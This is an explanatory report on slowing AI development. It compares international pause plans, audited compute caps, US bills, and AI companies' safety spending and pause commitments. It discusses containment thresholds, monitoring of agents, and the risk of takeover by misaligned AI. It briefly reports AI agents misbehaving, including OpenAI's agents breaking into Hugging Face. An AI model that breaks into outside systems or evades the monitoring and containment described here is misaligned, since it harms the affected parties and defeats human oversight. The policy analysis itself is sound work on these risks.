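Carlsmith's figures are less reassuring. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. A project with 1.5% would take about four years. It would then only match the models of 2029, but it might reach superintelligence in less than another six years. Catching up alone would take this project ten years if the halving time were about 20 months.

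One reason to expect progress that slow is that a hidden project would have few chips for experiments. In the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, while the world has about 200 million. Plan A also steers companies towards improving models through larger training runs instead of better algorithms, and a hidden project can't copy those runs. But Carlsmith warns that automated research could make algorithms improve faster than in the past.

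The plan also requires companies to publish all their AI research, which addresses a problem Carlsmith considers one of the hardest for an international slowdown. Inspectors have to know how a more capable model works before approving it, and each country would assume that its rival's inspectors were passing on the secrets. Publishing everything leaves no secrets to steal, but the leading country gives up its advantage in algorithms, and hidden projects can use the published research.

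Critics worry that someone will discover a method so efficient that chip controls wouldn't catch the modest hardware it needs. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that such leaps have been rare and that nothing in Plan A would obviously make them more common. Over a decade or two, though, ordinary improvements in chips and algorithms could have the same effect.

The deal could also collapse. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A therefore aims to finish within about a decade. If it moved too slowly and the deal collapsed first, the world would be back in a race with the alignment work incomplete.

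A deal strong enough to last has dangers of its own. Carlsmith worries mainly that international restraint could concentrate power, because whoever enforces the limits may end up controlling AI development too. Reliably detecting secret work on algorithms would take surveillance that he finds much scarier than tracking chips.

The scenario also assumes that the American government makes only good choices, though other countries act in their own interests. Kokotajlo doesn't expect people to solve alignment in time. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes his co-author Thomas Larsen as saying the world is on track for a "really scary status quo".

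### Plan S: stopping sooner

MIRI, whose leaders think people have to solve alignment before AI can do it for them, wants an international agreement to stop AI progress sooner. This proposal is known as Plan S. Inspectors would again track chips, but their job would be easier because they wouldn't have to decide which new models were safe enough to approve. Some supporters would also dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, so that a country that broke the agreement couldn't quickly rebuild.

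Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced people work on alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, and the enhanced researchers would still be few and think at human speed. Emulated brains could run much faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the technology. He thinks AI could help a lot with that research, but Plan S might stop AI development before AI was capable enough to help.

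One commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* prefers Plan S because Plan A hands over power to AI in little more than a decade. The reply is that a ban on all AI progress could not last forever, and when it ended, the world would face the same choices again, perhaps with a stronger China. A hidden project would also matter more under Plan S, because everyone else's models would stand still and even a small project could eventually have the most capable AI in the world. Under Plan A, other models would keep improving and stay well ahead of it.

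In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks people worry too much about stopping for too long. She considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little, and sees little risk that people would fail to restart something so valuable.

The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends heavily on whether contained models at the level of top experts can do conceptual alignment research that people can trust. If they can, Plan A yields an enormous amount of research by allowing capability to rise to that level. If they can't, Plan A brings the world closer to the upper threshold for little benefit, and Plan S is safer for as long as it holds.

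### Plan C: spending a lead

Greenblatt and Larsen's Alignment Roadmap sets out Plan C, which requires agreement only from the leaders of one company that is at most a year ahead of its competitors. The company keeps advancing until its models reach Min-H, the lowest capability at which a handoff to AI systems could work, and then pauses. It spends most of its lead on alignment and on preparing the handoff, and leaves the rest for those systems to use afterward.

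This applies Carlsmith's timing argument to a very small budget. The later the company stops, the more its models can help, but the more they resemble the models it is worried about. Going beyond Min-H adds little, because people would already be the bottleneck.

Greenblatt and Larsen would change the timing in some circumstances. A company with an unusually long lead could pause once before Min-H and again on reaching it. If containment might fail before Min-H, they guess that, with so little time, it is better to accept some of that risk and save the lead for the handoff than to stop earlier. If rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's models and algorithms, slowing down barely reduces the leader's lead, because its rivals slow down too.

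The company's leaders decide for themselves whether their models have reached Min-H and how far behind their rivals are, and nobody outside the company checks. A mistake about either could ruin the plan. Suppose the company believes it has a six-month lead, but the true lead is equally likely to be three, six or nine months. If it pauses for five months, there is a one-in-three chance that a rival overtakes it.

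Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse than this and push past the thresholds. Even if a company follows Plan C, they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. They recommend the plan only as a good use of limited resources. One of the best uses of the company's lead is to get others to agree to a longer pause. The company could use its models to help design ways to verify an agreement, search for hidden projects, and show governments how serious the risks are.

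### Compute reallocation: slowing research within companies

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something that companies could start without a treaty. Each company would publish how it divides its computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the company would then move most of its capabilities computing to other uses. The proposal gives this example:

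| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, the share for safety and other research nearly triples. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15% on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

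The square-root rule from Cotra's growth model suggests this is plausible. Going from 64% to 15% leaves a little under a quarter of the original computing power. If research labour stayed the same, algorithmic progress would run at about half its former pace. The slowdown could be greater, because the cap also covers the computing power that runs AI researchers.

To check compliance, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. People and AI systems would then classify the jobs. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research. This rule would close a loophole but also restrict some alignment research, probably including work on making models follow instructions more reliably.

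The company might publish its figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 other projects, picked at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If 10% of the supposedly harmless computing power were really going to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including some of it (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% were, the chance would fall to 45%. Even if the sample included a disguised project, someone would still have to recognise it from its description.

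Dean and Larsen (2026) say in the fuller, website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company could use computing power outside the audited system or mislabel its research. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

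Larsen and Dean say a year's delay most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up Plan A or Plan S. The audits they propose would be useful under nearly any agreement, because a company can evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on chips nobody checks.

Companies may not accept a cap voluntarily. A week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for the tools to pace AI development, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested four ways for the US government to impose a slowdown:

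- **A temporary pause.** Companies could, for instance, have to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies might have to spend 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for everything else.
- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. At the pace METR measured in November, those models would have less than a fifth of the time horizon of the newest ones.
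- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government might require it to stay below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

Lifland and colleagues consider the last option the best in principle, but it would be the hardest to run. Their example limit of 1% risk a month is also very loose, because a constant risk at that level adds up to about 11% in a year.

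The usual objection is that American limits would let China win. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies partly depend on American progress, because they train on the outputs of American models and can steal algorithms. Slower progress in the United States would therefore slow China too, though less than a joint agreement would.

### Whether a company should stop alone

A company could also stop by itself, and its employees could resign. In October 2026, Scott Alexander argued in *Against SURA* that activists were putting too much emphasis on these unilateral steps. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the idea that people who believe their company is building something catastrophic should leave and warn the public.

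Alexander does support a pause. In *Open Thread 427*, he complains that opponents of pausing keep falsely claiming that it has to be unilateral. In a later reply, partly quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. If both fail, he wants those companies to be in a position to try Plan C, which depends on their still having a lead to use.

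Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that companies need a lead and some market power to afford precautions such as more monitoring. He says that if the leading companies paused now, others would catch up and all of them would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. Anthropic has called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, but it too thinks a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less, according to an account from Fudan University.

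Irving (2026) gives the strongest reply to Alexander in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, arguing that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. A company with a six-month lead that paused for two months would still have about four months of it left.

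Irving also doubts that it is any easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do. To keep that promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies rarely do.

The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the alternative, Plan C as Alexander describes it, amounts in practice to an openly nationalistic race. In both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can, so that they have time to act before the bad side does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop, and that the practical differences between the two sides of the debate are smaller than they look.

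One company leaving the race has a limited direct effect. If the second company is three months behind, the most capable models arrive about three months later, or somewhat later if it was relying on the leader's work. Any larger benefit has to come from persuading others. A permanent exit might be more persuasive because the company gives up more, but it can't be undone if it fails. Irving's version risks much less, and companies can do something like it. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI paused part of its training without waiting for its rivals.

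### Bills in the US Congress

A law could partly resolve this dilemma by making American companies slow down together. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

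The proposals differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. A rule that applies only at release would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

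The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a law for holding capability inside the window. But it is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028. In April, Kokotajlo forecast an even chance that AI would be able to automate coding by then. Larsen and Dean want their cap to start a year and a half earlier, in about January 2027.

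## Whether developers spend their effort on alignment

Until a law takes effect, AI companies decide for themselves how much effort to put into alignment during the window. OpenAI made a large public promise in 2023 and, by most accounts, delivered a small fraction of it. Anthropic estimates that safety work takes about 6% of its research computing, and it no longer promises to pause whenever its safety work falls behind. But both companies slowed some of their training in 2026 after their agents misbehaved.

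### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team, who said the team never got close to that amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

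*Sam Altman and OpenAI* summarizes Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI, which drew on more than a hundred interviews. Another summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, puts the alignment team's actual share of computing power at 1% to 2%, often on the company's oldest hardware.

Nobody had defined the promise well enough to enforce it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. A share of 1% to 2% falls short on the first two readings but fits the third, and the team was dissolved before anyone could find out whether the rest would come.

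The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total had tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount, even delivered in full, would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

The team did publish a study of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the problem Anthropic later gave to its automated researchers. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of chips prevented more ambitious work. The team's budget depended heavily on its co-leader, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who lost his influence after voting to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that, though another said it had existed from the start.

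In May 2024, Sutskever left, his co-leader Jan Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 people. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasize testing models in development more than theoretical work for later ones. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August.

### What companies spend now

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development computing from 13 to 20 July.

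That share may understate the effort. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Its weak-to-strong experiment, for instance, cost only about $18,000. The share also covers a single week, and none of Anthropic's three published measurements counts staff. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor the numbers.

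Larsen and Dean's proposal to reallocate computing power includes an example of a disclosure, with 64% for capabilities research and 4% for other research. The example is not evidence of what any company spends, but it is roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure, because 4% of all computing power is about 6% of the 68% that goes to research. If Anthropic divides its computing power similarly, safety research gets about 4% of the total.

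A company can also change its safety share by relabelling work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary of capabilities research is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

OpenAI now uses a lot of compute to monitor its agents. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure similar to the one OpenAI promised in 2023, but that promise was for alignment research. Monitoring is a countermeasure, and developers learn little from it about how to align later models.

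| Figure | What it is | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power | A promise | No agreed way to count it |
| 1% to 2% at OpenAI | Journalists' account of actual use | Known only through interviews and documents |
| 6% of Anthropic's research computing | The company's estimate of actual use | One week in July 2026 |
| 4% in Larsen and Dean's split | An example | Describes no real company |
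| About 20% extra at OpenAI | The cost of monitoring | Not alignment research |
| 25% of all computing power | A minimum that Lifland and colleagues suggest for published safety research | A proposal |

Raising safety's share of research computing might slow capabilities research only slightly. Suppose a company increased that share from 6% to 24% and kept the same staff in each area. Under the square-root rule in Cotra's growth model, alignment research would go twice as fast, while capabilities research, whose share would fall from 94% to 76%, would slow by about 10%. If alignment research depends less on computing power than the rule assumes, the gain would be smaller and the company would also have to move staff to alignment.

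The computing power could come from customers instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research reduces service but doesn't delay new capabilities, so the company keeps its technical lead. In the baseline simulation, moving them early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

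Those results depend on the model's assumption about how much risk safety research can remove. Gan's customer-funded plan funds more safety research in the same amount of time, whereas Larsen and Dean's plan moves computing power to customers to delay dangerous AI.

### Changes to promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original commitment, quoted in PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

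Anthropic loosened some related commitments in 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In March, it stopped promising to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, the same month it first applied its stricter security standard, it decided that the standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around safeguards, and that a few employees stealing a model would add little to that danger.

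In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that more powerful models were available by the time longer studies ended. It said this made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It also said that federal action had been slow and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

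The July 2026 version of the policy commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

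In other situations, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but doesn't promise to. If a rival is close behind and careless, neither commitment applies.

Both commitments also take effect late in the window. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. The July revision adds that the second test isn't met if AI assistance merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. This threshold is close to Min-H, the minimum for a handoff, so Anthropic could advance at full speed through most of the window without breaking either commitment.

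Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, prefer honest commitments to ones a company won't keep, but they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

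Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals, which it grades itself on, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies continuing largely by comparing its risks with those of rivals, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. These rules make a decision to continue more visible, but the company still decides.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

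On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who now runs his own company.

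OpenAI supported the letter in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company said AI development may someday accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

The signatures show that some people with real influence over budgets are concerned about speed. But the signatories ask for the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary. The letter doesn't commit any company to slow down now or to give alignment researchers more staff or chips.

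### Why companies keep advancing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if both refuse.

Suppose two equally matched companies compete for business worth 10 points. They split it evenly if they both pause or both advance, but a company that advances alone gets nine points and leaves its rival one. Each company that advances also raises the risk of catastrophe, which lowers each company's expected result by three points. The table gives Company A's result first.

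| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| **A advances** | 6, −2 | −1, −1 |

Whatever B does, A gains four points of business by advancing and loses three to the added risk, for a net gain of one. B faces the same choice, so both advance and end up with −1 each, though they would have had 5 each if both had paused.

The result depends on how risky the companies believe advancing is. If A thought it would lose five points from the added risk of advancing, it would pause even if B didn't, but if it thought the risk was negligible, it would see no reason for either company to pause.

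**A large lead** reduces what a company gains by advancing. If A could keep seven points of business while it paused, advancing would add at most two more, less than the three points of risk. Anthropic's first commitment covers this case. Its second commitment matters more as a promise, because a company can still gain by advancing when an equally matched rival is being careful.

Regulation can change the choice for both companies at once. In this example, a penalty of more than one point for advancing would make pausing the better choice, if regulators could detect violations. Both companies would then get five points, so they could reasonably support a rule that limited them both. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need a bigger role.

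**Liability** makes a company count harm to other people as well as to itself. If A expected to pay more than one extra point in damages, it would pause. Liability works better for limited harms than for the worst ones, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. It could also make spending figures more trustworthy. Larsen and Dean suggest putting the figures in companies' financial disclosures, where false statements have legal consequences.

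**Alignment work that improves products** reduces what a developer loses by pausing. If A could earn more than one extra point by using the pause to make its agents more reliable, it would do better to pause. But customers mainly pay for fixes to failures they notice. They have little reason to pay for conceptual research on models that don't exist yet, so this incentive is weakest for some of the research that AI currently does worst.

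Real companies have options between advancing at full speed and stopping. They can move some computing power to alignment, as in Gan's model, or slow one kind of training. A company that won't pause may still take these smaller steps because it would lose less business.

### What companies are likely to do

In the Alignment Roadmap for *AI 2040*, Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to increase capabilities too quickly and pass both Min-H and Max-C, the limit of what they can contain. They also expect companies to hand off too late and without really deciding to. People would try to stay involved, but AI development would become too fast for them to follow. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives will push hard to stay ahead of competitors, so few would put everything into safety if it meant letting a rival overtake them.

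This prediction is a guess, but the superalignment team's experience and Anthropic's policy changes support it. In both cases, a company made a demanding promise about a later stage of AI, then withdrew it or failed to keep it as competition increased.

The best contrary evidence is that companies took several safety steps in 2026 that did not depend on a rival doing the same. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face incident and accepted the cost of the new monitoring. Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. But by late September, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Anthropic had also withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, though no threshold in its policy required this.

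But these were mostly responses to dangers the companies had already seen, such as a break-in or a model's hacking scores. A pause at Min-H might have to be based on much weaker evidence. Cotra points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can check. So a company that responds well to incidents could still miss the right time to stop.

Voluntary policies have also done some good. Anthropic says its original policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. One company could manage these safeguards by itself, while the commitments Anthropic dropped were the ones it thought it might not be able to meet alone.

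Developers' automated alignment programmes are another reason for some optimism. Anthropic's agents have already reduced several measurable alignment failures at low cost, so a company may be able to do much more of this work without greatly increasing its safety budget.

AI labour is growing quickly, but most of it may go to work other than alignment. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That figure covers all AI research. In the July snapshot, AI-driven research used about 12% of research computing, twice as much as safety work. More automation will help alignment keep up only if companies devote enough of it to that work.

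People also have to check what the agents do. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Outside testers are struggling too, because of the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).
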